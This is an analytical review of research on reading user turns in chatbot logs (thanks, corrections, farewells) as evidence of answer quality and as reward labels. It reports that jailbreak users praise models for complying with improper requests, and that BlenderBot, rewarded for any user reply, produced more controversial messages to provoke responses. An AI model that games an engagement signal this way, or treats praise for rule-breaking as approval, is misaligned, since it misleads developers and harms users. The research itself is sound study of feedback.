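Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted part of a user's message as feedback if it referred to the model's last answer. They divided feedback into four negative categories and one positive one. One of them then read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in the LMSYS collection, setting aside any that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all:

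| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the request again in other words | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Only points out an error | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
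| Positive feedback | Confirms that the model did well, possibly thanking it | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A second annotator also labelled the first 100 conversations. The two agreed fairly well on which turns contained feedback (kappa = 0.65). Where both found feedback, they chose the same category 79 per cent of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted categories that need little interpretation, and they note that annotators can usually recognise positive feedback by its vocabulary, such as "ty", "great!" or "that's correct". But a user who types "that's correct" is making a claim about the answer, while one who types "ty" may only be ending the conversation. Some of the nine positive cases may therefore be ritual turns, and real praise may be even rarer than the table shows.

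To search more conversations, the researchers described the five categories to a language model, Mixtral, and asked it to copy out any feedback it found. In the conversations they had already annotated, Mixtral found 134 passages, of which 58 matched the annotator's, a precision of 0.43. Its recall, the share of the annotator's passages that it found, was 0.58. When the category also had to match, precision fell to 0.28 and recall to 0.38, though Mixtral never confused positive feedback with negative.

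Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. In one chat, a user said they were interested in how the model worked, read its explanation, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, and the annotator labelled it a new question.

The researchers then ran the same search on about 334,000 conversations and extracted about 174,000 cases, with roughly 15 negative cases for every positive one, compared with about ten in the annotated sample. They don't find this surprising, because thanking a model brings the user little practical benefit, unlike correcting it. But the search has a precision of 0.43, so more than half of the extracted cases could be mistakes, and both the total and the ratio are rough.

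The results also depended heavily on the categories. In another test, the researchers left them out and asked Mixtral to find any signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and rate them from 1 to 5. It marked 693 passages, and none matched the annotator's. It often marked the user's opening request, which comes before any answer and so can't be a reaction to one.

### Errors that users let pass

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the LMSYS chats with an older collection. Petrak and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, had annotated errors and users' responses to them in six sets of dialogues. Only one of the six, from *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), contained open-ended chat between people and a program. In a sample of 100 of its conversations, the annotators found 48 errors but only 11 user turns with feedback.

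The 11 turns dealt with at most 11 of the 48 errors, so users let at least 37 pass without comment. A developer who looked only for complaints would have missed at least three-quarters of the program's mistakes.

In the newer LMSYS chats, users gave negative feedback about 41 times per 100 conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users now expect more and can talk to models more naturally. The type of user may also matter. The users in the older collection were crowd-workers (people paid to do small tasks online) who were told to chat naturally. They had no problem of their own to solve, so they had little reason to insist on a better answer.

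Petrak and colleagues had a category for users who ignore an error and continue. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because it requires the errors in the model's answers to be marked first, and nobody had marked them for LMSYS. Their counts therefore can't show how many errors LMSYS users ignored.

### Reading every turn

Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. They reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 when they also had to choose among the four negative categories.

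Liu and colleagues found that more than half of user turns later in a conversation contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and positive feedback was rare. The rate is high partly because they used LMSYS chats in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. But Liu and colleagues picked the WildChat conversations at random, and in 30 of those 34 they counted the user's second message as feedback.

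Each turn could have only one label. One user wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which Liu and colleagues describe as part positive and part negative. They found only five such turns, so the rule hardly affects their totals, but the label for each one leaves out either the positive or the negative part.

### Praise for breaking the rules

The same study contains the best evidence from real logs that users praise a model to influence what it does next. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find feedback in both collections. From each collection, they took 1,000 user messages whose answers received positive feedback, 1,000 whose answers received negative feedback, and 1,000 at random. They scored each message for toxicity (abusive or offensive language) and scored similar samples for quality, using seven criteria such as how specific the request was.

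In both collections, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise also had the lowest average quality score, at 0.18, compared with 0.23 for those that led to complaints and 0.31 for random ones. Many came from users trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules. These users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

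In WildChat, by contrast, requests that led to praise had a slightly higher quality score than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that these users may have been praising good answers to clear, challenging requests. These users also used the service more for everyday tasks than LMSYS users did.

Praise in WildChat also varied by task. Requests that led to praise scored higher on average than random requests on the criterion of creativity (0.55 versus 0.24) and lower on technical accuracy (0.13 versus 0.22). A model that receives many requests for stories may therefore get more praise than one that mostly fixes code, even if its answers are no better.

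These comparisons depend on a detector that was poor at identifying praise. When Liu and colleagues tested it on their fully labelled conversations, only about 26 per cent of the turns it marked as positive were positive. Random mistakes would make the groups look more alike, so they can't easily explain the differences. But if the detector made more mistakes in certain kinds of chat, such as jailbreak attempts, it could have produced a false difference.

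The study bases its explanation of users' motives on reading examples and doesn't count how much of the praise was instrumental. A user who gets a forbidden answer may also be sincerely pleased with it, but that praise is for the model's compliance, and the answer may still be wrong or harmful.

### From liked chats to a list of signs

Researchers at Microsoft let users' clicks determine which signs to look for. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, call their method SPUR. It starts with conversations that users have rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and has three steps:

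1. GPT-4 reads a liked conversation and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction. It must base them on the user's words and may answer "none". It does the same for dissatisfaction in disliked conversations.
2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons into a satisfaction rubric, a list of up to ten signs. Because the reasons don't all fit into one request, it works through them in batches of 100, adding the current list to each new batch. It makes a second list for dissatisfaction.
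3. GPT-4 reads a new conversation and decides whether each of the twenty signs is present. If so, it gives the sign 1 to 10 points for its likely effect on the user's overall satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

For Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general chat assistant, the satisfaction list included gratitude, positive feedback, follow-up questions and the absence of frustration. It also included corrections, if the user made them cooperatively and politely. The dissatisfaction list included repeated requests, abrupt changes of topic, and conversations that ended suddenly before the user got what they came for.

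If GPT-4 applied these lists to the chat about the cake tin, it might give 7 points for the thanks, 6 for "great", 5 for the absence of frustration and 4 for the user's polite objection about the tin's area. The chat would score 22 if GPT-4 found no signs of dissatisfaction. The objection would raise the score even though it was the best evidence in the log that the first answer was wrong. This can make sense for a measure of satisfaction, because a user who patiently corrects a model may still be happy with it, but it makes the score unreliable as a measure of how good the answers were.

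The method predicted users' clicks fairly well. Lin and colleagues derived the lists from only 0.8 per cent of their 50,000 Copilot conversations and tested them on others. SPUR scored 75.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 68.3 without the lists, and a publicly available reward model trained on other people's judgments of answers scored 52.7.

### Gratitude and the like button

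Lin and colleagues also provide the best evidence against dismissing thanks as mere ritual. They compared scores for each of the twenty signs in liked and disliked conversations, and all of them differed significantly. Gratitude scored higher in the liked conversations, which we would not expect if users thanked Copilot equally often whatever they thought of it.

It is less clear how much a bare "thanks" contributed, because the sign covers any user who "thanks or compliments" the assistant, and compliments could account for much of the difference. GPT-4 also drew up the lists of signs from liked and disliked chats, so it is unsurprising that those signs distinguish the two. When a study includes many conversations, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

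The clicks are limited evidence too, because the few users who rate answers may be more talkative or more polite than the rest. Some may also have clicked "like" partly because they had just said thank you, which the experiment with suggested thanks makes plausible.

Lin and colleagues also compared what users clicked with what they wrote. They trained two small classifiers, one for gratitude and one for negative feedback, and ran them on a week of Copilot conversations. Users gave more of their positive feedback by clicking and more of their negative feedback in words. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation of why users seldom click "dislike".

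A developer who collects only clicks will therefore overestimate how satisfied users are, and one who reads only messages will underestimate it. However, the comparison is narrow because the classifiers looked for only one positive sign and one negative sign. Users also show dissatisfaction by rephrasing a question and satisfaction by building on an answer.

### A farewell as a sign of satisfaction

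Lin and colleagues drew up separate lists for other systems, including one for the MultiWOZ booking dialogues. One sign of satisfaction on the MultiWOZ list is "Farewell", which applies when the user ends the conversation politely without complaining or asking for more help.

Users may say goodbye politely, as people do on the telephone, whether or not they got the booking they wanted. The second half of the definition is more useful, though a user who asks for nothing more may also have given up.

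Other researchers added the satisfaction labels to the MultiWOZ dialogues afterwards, so the labels aren't the users' own clicks. The farewell may have been included in the list because these labellers took a polite ending as a sign of satisfaction, and GPT-4 then learned to do the same.

The lists don't transfer well from one system to another. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot lists with ones made for MultiWOZ, F1 on the booking dialogues improved by about 21 per cent. The gain on two other collections was 9 to 10 per cent. Some of the MultiWOZ signs, such as confirming a booking, have no equivalent in general chat.

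### Nine signs in WildChat

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, adapted these lists to find feedback in WildChat, which they then used to build training data. They settled on nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Expert annotators also labelled a sample of messages, and the table gives the share of their satisfaction labels that went to each sign:

| Sign | What the user does | Share |
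|---|---|---|
| Praise | Uses words such as "excellent", or emojis | 30.4% |
| Gratitude | Thanks or compliments the model | 19.8% |
| Getting there | Says the answer is improving but isn't fully satisfied | 18.4% |
| Acknowledgment | Confirms that they understood or agreed | 15.6% |
| Compliance | Follows the model's suggestions | 4.6% |
| Humour | Jokes with the model or challenges it in a friendly way | 3.5% |
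| Positive closure | Ends on a positive note without asking for more | 2.8% |
| Learning | Shows curiosity and satisfaction with the information | 2.8% |
| Personal details | Shares details or opinions about themselves | 2.1% |

An acknowledgment such as "okay" may be what conversation analysts call a sequence-closing third, and a positive closure may be a pre-closing or a farewell. Acknowledgment, positive closure and gratitude together account for 38 per cent of the labels. Some of the praise may also be ritual, as in "brilliant, next question". "Getting there" is probably more informative, because a user who says the second draft is better has compared it with the first.

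GPT-4 checked all 148,715 multi-turn conversations in the collection for the eighteen signs. It found at least one sign of satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7 per cent) and at least one sign of dissatisfaction in 13,582 (9.1 per cent). Shi and colleagues warn that their data overrepresents dissatisfied users, because people are more likely to give feedback when something is wrong. Half of the annotators' dissatisfaction labels were for requests to revise an answer, and another 19 per cent were for pointing out factual errors.

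Other researchers found much more feedback in the same collection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat. Liu and colleagues found it in 30 of 34 second messages. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that fewer than 13 per cent of conversations contained any. The ratio of negative to positive feedback also varies, from about 15 to one in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' LMSYS data to 2.5 to one in Shi and colleagues' conversations.

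Differences in definition probably explain much of this. Shi and colleagues have nine categories of user satisfaction, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues have one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also treat every request for clarification as negative feedback, though a mild form of it. Lin and colleagues' list for Copilot includes curious follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. Errors by the labelling models also contribute. In a test against human labels, GPT-4 found only 48 per cent of the messages that expressed dissatisfaction.

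### Recognising a sign and learning from it

That test used 50 conversations with more than 500 messages. The annotators agreed with each other more on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.70) than on dissatisfaction (0.54). GPT-4 also agreed with their final labels more on satisfaction (0.69) than on dissatisfaction (0.50). A developer might conclude that signs of satisfaction are more reliable evidence.

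But these figures only measure whether people and models apply a definition in the same way. In the cake chat, any two annotators would agree that "great, thanks, bye" contains gratitude, but they might disagree about whether "Multiply everything by 1.25?" expresses dissatisfaction. The farewell is easier to label because its wording is conventional, which is also why it reveals little about the new quantities. The question is harder to label, but it shows that the user had read the number in the answer.

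Human checks can't solve this problem if they rely on the same assumptions as the model's scores. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model scored users' satisfaction with answers on a five-point scale, and human reviewers agreed with its scores in more than 87 per cent of cases. The reviewers also looked at the emotional words in users' messages and took thanks in the next message as a sign of satisfaction with the previous answer. Their agreement therefore can't show whether users who say thank you are more satisfied.

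*Conv-to-Bench* (2026) is stricter and counts thanks as positive feedback only if they clearly refer to the usefulness of the previous answer. "Thanks, that fixed the build error" would count, and "great, thanks, bye" probably wouldn't. A developer using this rule would miss some sincere approval from users who say only "thanks".

Complaints also need interpretation. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback contained something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It found such content in only 47.9 per cent. A human annotator checked 165 of these judgements and agreed with 86 per cent. In one example without such content, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The complaint is sincere and depends on the answer, but it tells a developer more about the user's diet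 than about the quality of the recipe, which may have been a good response to the original request.

### Thanks after a wrong answer

None of these studies compares how often users say thank you after answers independently judged right and after answers judged wrong. Lin and colleagues compared thanks with clicks, and Shi and colleagues' annotators judged satisfaction from users' messages. Both studies therefore measure what users felt or seemed to feel, so a user who is pleased with a wrong answer counts as satisfied.

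The older chatbot conversations come closer, because Petrak and colleagues' annotators marked the errors. But their categories for users' responses didn't include positive feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added that category later and left it out of their comparison. Nobody has reported how many of the 48 errors drew thanks from users.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 study includes deliberately wrong answers. A language model made small changes to good answers, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Human annotators checked 64 of the altered technical answers and confirmed that 92 per cent were wrong. But the same model also wrote the simulated user's complaint about each error, so the user always noticed it.

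In one example, the original answer gives a database command that deletes inactive accounts. The altered version omits the "inactive" condition, so the command deletes every account. A real user in a hurry might well type "thanks" before running it.

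## How far should one user turn change an estimate of quality?

A developer can usually estimate how good an answer is before looking at the user's next turn, if only from how often the model gets that kind of request right. The turn should raise or lower that estimate depending on how much more or less often users write such a turn after good answers than after bad ones.

### The rule for updating

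Let P(good) be the chance that an answer is good before anyone looks at the user's turn, and P(turn | good) the chance that a user produces this turn after a good answer. Multiplying them gives the chance that both happen. Dividing the result by P(turn), the overall chance of such a turn, gives the chance that the answer was good, given the turn. The same steps work for bad answers:

- P(good | turn) = P(good) × P(turn | good) / P(turn)
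- P(bad | turn) = P(bad) × P(turn | bad) / P(turn)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(turn):

P(good | turn) / P(bad | turn) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(turn | good) / P(turn | bad)]

The odds of a good answer after the user's turn equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 4 mean four good answers for every bad one, a probability of 4/5. If the ratio is 1, the estimate doesn't change, however warm the user's words are.

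Doctors can use the same rule to interpret test results. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of about 10 for a positive result. If an 80-year-old man has an 80 per cent chance of having the cancer, a positive test raises it to about 98 per cent. For a 25-year-old with a 0.5 per cent chance, the same result raises it to less than 5 per cent.

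The meaning of "good" has to stay fixed throughout the calculation. Thanks may have a lower ratio if "good" means that the answer was correct than if it means that the user was satisfied. In the examples below, "good" means correct.

### Thanks, corrections and their absence

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's answers are good, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that any given answer is good. Users say thanks after 60 per cent of good answers and 50 per cent of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. Thanks therefore raise the odds to 4.8 to 1, and the probability to 4.8/5.8, or about 83 per cent. Counting gives the same result, because among 1,000 answers, the 800 good ones receive 480 thanks and the 200 bad ones receive 100, so 480 of the 580 thanks follow a good answer.

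Suppose also that users correct the model after 5 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of bad ones. The ratio is 5/40, or 0.125, which lowers the odds from 4 to 0.5 and the probability to about 33 per cent. The absence of a turn has a ratio too:

| What the user does | After good answers | After bad answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says thanks | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 83% |
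| Doesn't say thanks | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 76% |
| Corrects the model | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 33% |
| Doesn't correct the model | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 86% |

With these figures, the lack of a correction is stronger evidence that an answer was good than a thank-you is. It would take between eleven and twelve independent thank-yous to cancel out one correction. Twelve from someone who always says thank you wouldn't be enough, because they mainly reflect that person's habit.

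The starting estimate matters as much here as it does for the two patients. If 95 per cent of answers are good and the ratios stay the same, an answer that a user corrects still has a 70 per cent chance of being good. As models improve, a larger share of corrections may therefore come from users who are mistaken.

The ratios may change from one setting to another, however. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies of medical tests, which found that healthy people were more likely to get a false positive where the disease was more common. Likewise, a developer should not assume that a ratio measured on a coding assistant will hold for a companion app.

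When users rarely react, a missing reaction is only weak evidence that they disliked the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a reaction such as copying an answer as requiring that the user both likes the answer and acts on it. In their example, people copy a satisfying answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from open-ended conversation, however much they like it.

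The same may be true of thanks. If users thanked a model after only 2 per cent of good answers and 1 per cent of bad ones, a turn without thanks would leave the estimate at almost exactly 80 per cent. A thank-you would raise it to 89 per cent.

### How pooling users can deceive

A developer who measures these rates across all users can find a strong signal where none exists. Suppose polite users say thanks 60 per cent of the time whatever the answer, and 90 per cent of the answers they get are good. Blunt users say thanks 10 per cent of the time whatever the answer, and 60 per cent of their answers are good. Each group receives 1,000 answers:

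| | Good answers | Thanks after them | Bad answers | Thanks after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite users | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Blunt users | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All users | 1,500 | 600 (40%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

In the pooled log, thanks are twice as likely after good answers as after bad ones, and this ratio of 2 raises the chance that a thanked answer is good from 75 to about 86 per cent. But among polite users alone, or blunt users alone, the ratio is 1. An answer to a polite user has a 90 per cent chance of being good with or without thanks, and an answer to a blunt user has a 60 per cent chance. Thanks change the pooled estimate only because they help the developer guess which kind of user is writing.

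The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls this pattern Yule's Association Paradox. In its example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but the connection disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

The illusion arises only if the groups differ both in how often they say thanks and in how good their answers are. If each group had received good answers 75 per cent of the time, users would have said thanks after 35 per cent of good answers and 35 per cent of bad ones. Polite users could well get better answers, for example by writing clearer requests or asking easier questions. Differences between tasks or languages can create the same illusion as differences between people.

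Pooling can also hide a real connection. In the encyclopedia's medical example, half of the patients recover whether or not they are treated. But treated patients recover more often than untreated ones among both men (about 61 per cent to 57) and women (about 44 per cent to 40).

If a developer knows nothing about the users and only wants to guess which answers in the log were good, the pooled ratio gives the right estimate for those with thanks, 86 per cent. It is misleading if the developer wants to know which of two answers to the same user was better, or whether better answers would bring more thanks, which in this example they would not.

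### Comparing rare signals with common ones

A likelihood ratio measures how much a turn should change the estimate of quality when that turn occurs. A developer planning how to use a whole log also needs to know how often such turns occur. Mutual information accounts for both by measuring how much a signal reduces uncertainty about quality on average.

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) defines the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. If 80 per cent of answers are good, learning that an answer is good gives 0.32 bits, and learning that it is bad gives 2.32. The average, 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, is 0.72 bits. This is the uncertainty about an answer's quality before the user reacts, and a perfect signal would remove all of it.

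In the invented example, 0.66 bits of uncertainty about an answer's quality remain when the user says thanks, which happens 58 per cent of the time, and 0.79 bits remain when the user doesn't. The weighted average is just under 0.72 bits, so checking for thanks reduces uncertainty by only about 0.005 bits per answer. Checking for corrections reduces it by 0.106 bits, more than twenty times as much, even though users correct only 12 per cent of answers.

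A stronger signal can still be less informative on average if it is rare enough. Suppose users report success, as in "that fixed the build error", after 2 per cent of good answers and 0.1 per cent of bad ones. Such a report is 20 times as likely after a good answer, so it raises the estimate from 80 to almost 99 per cent. But because these reports are so rare, their mutual information with answer quality is only 0.004 bits, slightly less than that of thanks. They are therefore useful for selecting a few examples of good work, but help about as little as thanks in estimating the quality of every answer in a log.

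A signal can also become less useful as it becomes more common. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with a language model playing the customer. They scored each customer turn as a sign of progress, friction or neither, then compared that score with those from the same stage of other attempts at the task. During training, signs of progress rose from 70 to 82.5 per cent of turns, while the share of turns whose scores differed from those in other attempts, and so could help to rank the attempts, fell from 86 to 82.5 per cent.

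A developer also can't simply add up the information from several signals. Benish analyses a study of 1,057 patients with suspected blood clots. A clinical assessment gave 0.111 bits of information on average and a blood test gave 0.125, but together they gave 0.197 rather than 0.236, because their information partly overlapped. "Thanks" and "bye" in the same message probably overlap much more.

Finally, crude categories lose information. Benish describes an exercise test of the heart in which sorting the results into positive and negative, instead of six levels, lost about a third of the information over most of the range. A program that marks "thanks" and "thanks, that fixed the build error" as equally positive loses information in the same way.

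### Last turns and the assistant's own farewell

A final thank-you should count for less than an earlier one. People use it to end the conversation, and it is unclear whether it refers to the last answer, an earlier answer, the whole conversation or nothing in particular.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that matching a user's reaction to the wrong answer does harm. Their smaller agent averaged 39.4 per cent on nine sets of test tasks when they matched each reaction with the work just before it. When they shifted the reactions by one turn, it scored 33.9 per cent, slightly below the 34.7 per cent it scored without any reactions. These were single training runs with simulated customers, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

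The end of a conversation may not reveal much about the user's overall opinion either. *Viola* (2021) describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa whose developers used software to score the satisfaction in users' voices. They found no correlation between these scores and users' ratings of the conversation, even when they looked only at the last turn, or the last two or three. Voice scores are not the same as typed words, but the result doesn't support the idea that a user's closing tone reflects their opinion of the whole conversation.

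An assistant can also prompt the farewell it receives. If it writes "Glad I could help, have a lovely day!", the user's "thanks, you too" completes a pair, as the second "bye" does on the telephone. Suppose that after such a message 90 per cent of users say thanks if the answer was good and 85 per cent if it was bad. Thanks then raise the estimated chance that the answer was good only from 80 to 81 per cent, while missing thanks lower it to 73. The idea that an assistant's farewell prompts thanks is an inference from how people exchange farewells, and the size of the effect is unknown.

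A model may also say goodbye only when the task seems complete. Users will then say "bye" more often after tasks that went well, but only because the model prompts them more often after those tasks. A developer could mistake the model's judgment for the user's, much as one could mistake politeness for quality in the pooled log.

### Errors that users discover later

Users can't react differently to good and bad answers until they can tell them apart. If a cake recipe gives the wrong baking time and the user has no reason to suspect it, they are as likely to say thanks as they would be if the time were right. Anything they type before the cake is in the oven therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

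Suppose that in half of the 200 bad answers in the earlier example, users can see the error at once and correct it 75 per cent of the time. In the other half the error is hidden, and users correct the model only 5 per cent of the time, as they do after good answers. The average correction rate for bad answers is still 40 per cent, but 95 of the 120 bad answers that users leave uncorrected contain a hidden error. The lack of a correction is therefore fair evidence against an obvious error but almost no evidence against a hidden one.

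Zhao and colleagues suggest that a user's reaction is informative when it shows what the agent's last step achieved, not simply when the conversation is long. Learning from reactions helped most in their telecom tasks, where simulated customers carried out steps on their own phones and reported what happened. On one set of these tasks, the larger agent's success rate rose from 26 to 84 per cent, whereas on two sets of retail tasks it fell slightly.

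### A ranking of user turns

The ranking below orders the main types of user turn by how much a single one should probably change an estimate of quality. It is inferred from evidence on conversation and chat logs, since no study has compared all of these turns with answer quality.

| Place | User turn | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports the result of trying the answer | Large, up or down | The user has seen what happened |
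| 2 | Corrects a specific error | Large, down | A good answer seldom prompts it, and others can check the claim |
| 3 | "No, I meant the city, not the state" | Large, down | Users know what they meant, though the answer may be true |
| 4 | "That's wrong", without a reason | Moderate, down | Objecting takes effort, but there is nothing to check |
| 5 | Rewords the request or changes a condition | Moderate, down | It often follows a failure, but the user may want another version |
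| 6 | Praises a particular feature of the answer | Moderate, up | The user has read it closely but may not have tested it |
| 7 | Asks a question about the answer | Small, up or down | Confusion and interest can produce the same words |
| 8 | Says "thanks" or "great" and continues | Small, up | The user doesn't need it to leave but may be closing a topic |
| 9 | Says "thanks" or "bye" and leaves | Very small, up | The moment calls for it |
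| 10 | Praises the model while asking for more | Close to none | The praise may be aimed at the next answer |

*Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best support for the middle of the table. It analyzes 2,061 exchanges from Cue:, a conversational search engine run by the Korean company Naver. Trained evaluators, not the users, rated how well each answer met the user's need, partly by checking whether it was factually correct. A language model then classified the user's next message.

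Answers had lower ratings when the user then criticised them, excluded a condition, replaced one condition with another or rephrased the request. Answers followed by a rephrased request tended to contain too little information. Requests for more information seemed to follow satisfactory but incomplete answers, which fits the low ranking of questions.

Kim and colleagues had a category for affirming an answer, but it wasn't among the actions whose ratings stood out. Affirmation may be poor evidence, or there may have been too little of it to test. The researchers also removed exchanges in which the engine completely failed or the evaluators couldn't tell what the user wanted, so the data exclude the worst answers and perhaps some of the clearest differences.

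Survey comments suggest that praise can be a more dependable sign of satisfaction than criticism. In *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026), only 6 per cent of people who wrote a positive comment about a product said they were dissatisfied with it. For a tutorial, negative comments didn't imply low satisfaction.

The difference may arise because people filling in a survey know that someone wants their opinion, and they don't need to praise a product to end a conversation. A satisfied customer may also use the comment box to suggest improvements. Although the survey measured satisfaction, not correctness, its result is a good reason not to assume that criticism is always stronger evidence than praise.

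Adjacent signals in the ranking could easily swap places depending on the product. On a service where users often test the model with false objections, "that's wrong" would rank below specific praise. It is harder to imagine a service where a final "bye" is better evidence of quality than a report that the code ran.

### Measurements to replace the invented figures

The most important measurement is how often each type of turn follows good answers and how often it follows bad ones. This requires a sample of answers whose quality someone has judged without seeing the user's reaction, by running the code, checking the facts or asking an expert. Clicks on "like" can't replace these judgments because politeness may affect them too.

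Weak signals need a large sample. With 1,000 judged answers, 800 of them good, a measured gap of ten percentage points between how often users say thanks after good answers and after bad ones would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. A 35-point gap in how often users make corrections would be easy to detect with the same sample.

The developer should then calculate the rates separately for each user, or at least for users with similar habits and tasks. Assigning better and worse models to users at random would also prevent the pooling illusion, because polite users would no longer get better answers than blunt ones. The developer should also separate the rates for thanks by position and by whether the assistant had already said goodbye.

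To measure errors that users notice only later, someone has to ask them again after they have had time to use the answer, and record when they noticed any fault. Whether a user comes back to the product is easier to measure but much less specific, because many things besides the quality of the answers affect it. Nam and colleagues compared the average sentiment of developers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four, and found a correlation of only 0.15.

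Developers can also usefully measure what each signal adds to the others. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied searches in which an AI-written summary appeared above the ordinary results, including 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine that users had rated themselves. Someone who spends a long time on a page listed below the summary may have found the summary inadequate, or may have become curious because of it. The researchers had a language model estimate satisfaction with and without each behaviour to see which ones changed the estimate. Developers could do the same with thanks, but to know whether thanks made the estimates more accurate, they would need to compare them with answers whose quality had been judged.

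The last figure to measure is the labelling program's error rate. Kim and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels on users' actions about 71 per cent of the time. If a program finds 70 per cent of corrections and wrongly marks 10 per cent of other turns as corrections, then with the invented rates it would mark 13 per cent of turns after good answers and 34 per cent after bad ones. A turn marked as a correction would then lower the estimate from 80 per cent to about 60, rather than 33.

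## How does a reward model come to take ritual for approval?

When a developer trains a model on labels from a chat log, one misread "thanks" can affect answers to other users. First, a person or program labels the polite turn as approval. A reward model then learns which answers tend to receive that label, and the policy learns to write more answers like them.

The label can also end up on the wrong message. Chat models reply to every message, so after the user's "great, thanks, bye", the log of the cake chat would probably end with something like "You're welcome, happy baking!" If the developer attaches the user's approval to the end of the chat, the label goes to this pleasantry, even though the user may have been approving of the new quantities.

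### Labels from the user's next turn

Developers drew labels from users' replies before they had language models that could apply long rubrics. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot for social conversation, and as many from its users. They tried several simple definitions of a good message. Under one, a message was good if the user replied at all. Under others, the reply had to be at least 5 or 20 words long, or a classifier had to label it positive or joyful.

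The positive and joyful replies also needed at least five words, because classifiers do poorly on very short messages and Pang and colleagues took a short reply as a sign that the user didn't want to engage. "Great, thanks, bye" has three words, so it would have counted against the answer before it under every definition except the first. Under the first, BlenderBot's goodbye would have counted as a failure because the user left without replying to it. These labels count an ordinary ending as disapproval, which is the opposite of the error in most later work.

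For each definition, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the chatbot's message, as a reward model does. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies at each turn and kept the one with the highest score. Crowd-workers preferred the replies chosen using the 20-word definition to BlenderBot's usual ones by 12 percentage points, and those chosen using the joyful definition by 9.5. Choosing replies that would keep the user talking brought no improvement.

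The definitions also changed how the chatbot behaved. When any reply counted as success, the share of controversial messages rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent, and the share of messages asking for information rose from 32.5 to 47.5 per cent. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking users into answering again. Under the joyful definition, controversial messages fell to 8.5 per cent. These side effects were not part of any label, but came from whatever led users to write the kind of turn the label rewarded.

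### A top score for "Thank you very much"

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, describe how the Chinese company Alibaba scores users' satisfaction with its chat assistant. As with the satisfaction rubrics for Copilot and WildChat, a language model helped to write the list of signs. The rubric has five levels:

| Score | What the user does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Praises the answer clearly, in words such as "Awesome", "Thank you very much" or "Well summarized" |
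| 4 | Accepts the answer by building on it, or ends with clear approval after a poor start |
| 3 | Shows neither approval nor disapproval, or jumps between topics |
| 2 | Points out errors, asks for changes or repeats the question |
| 1 | Rejects the answer completely, for example with insults or sarcasm |

"Thank you very much" and "Well summarized" both earn five points, although only the second describes the answer. If a chat fits several levels, how well it ends determines the score. The cake chat would probably score 4 or 5, since the objection came before the thanks. The same might be true of the call in which a tenant without hot water argued with a housing association's employee before the two thanked each other.

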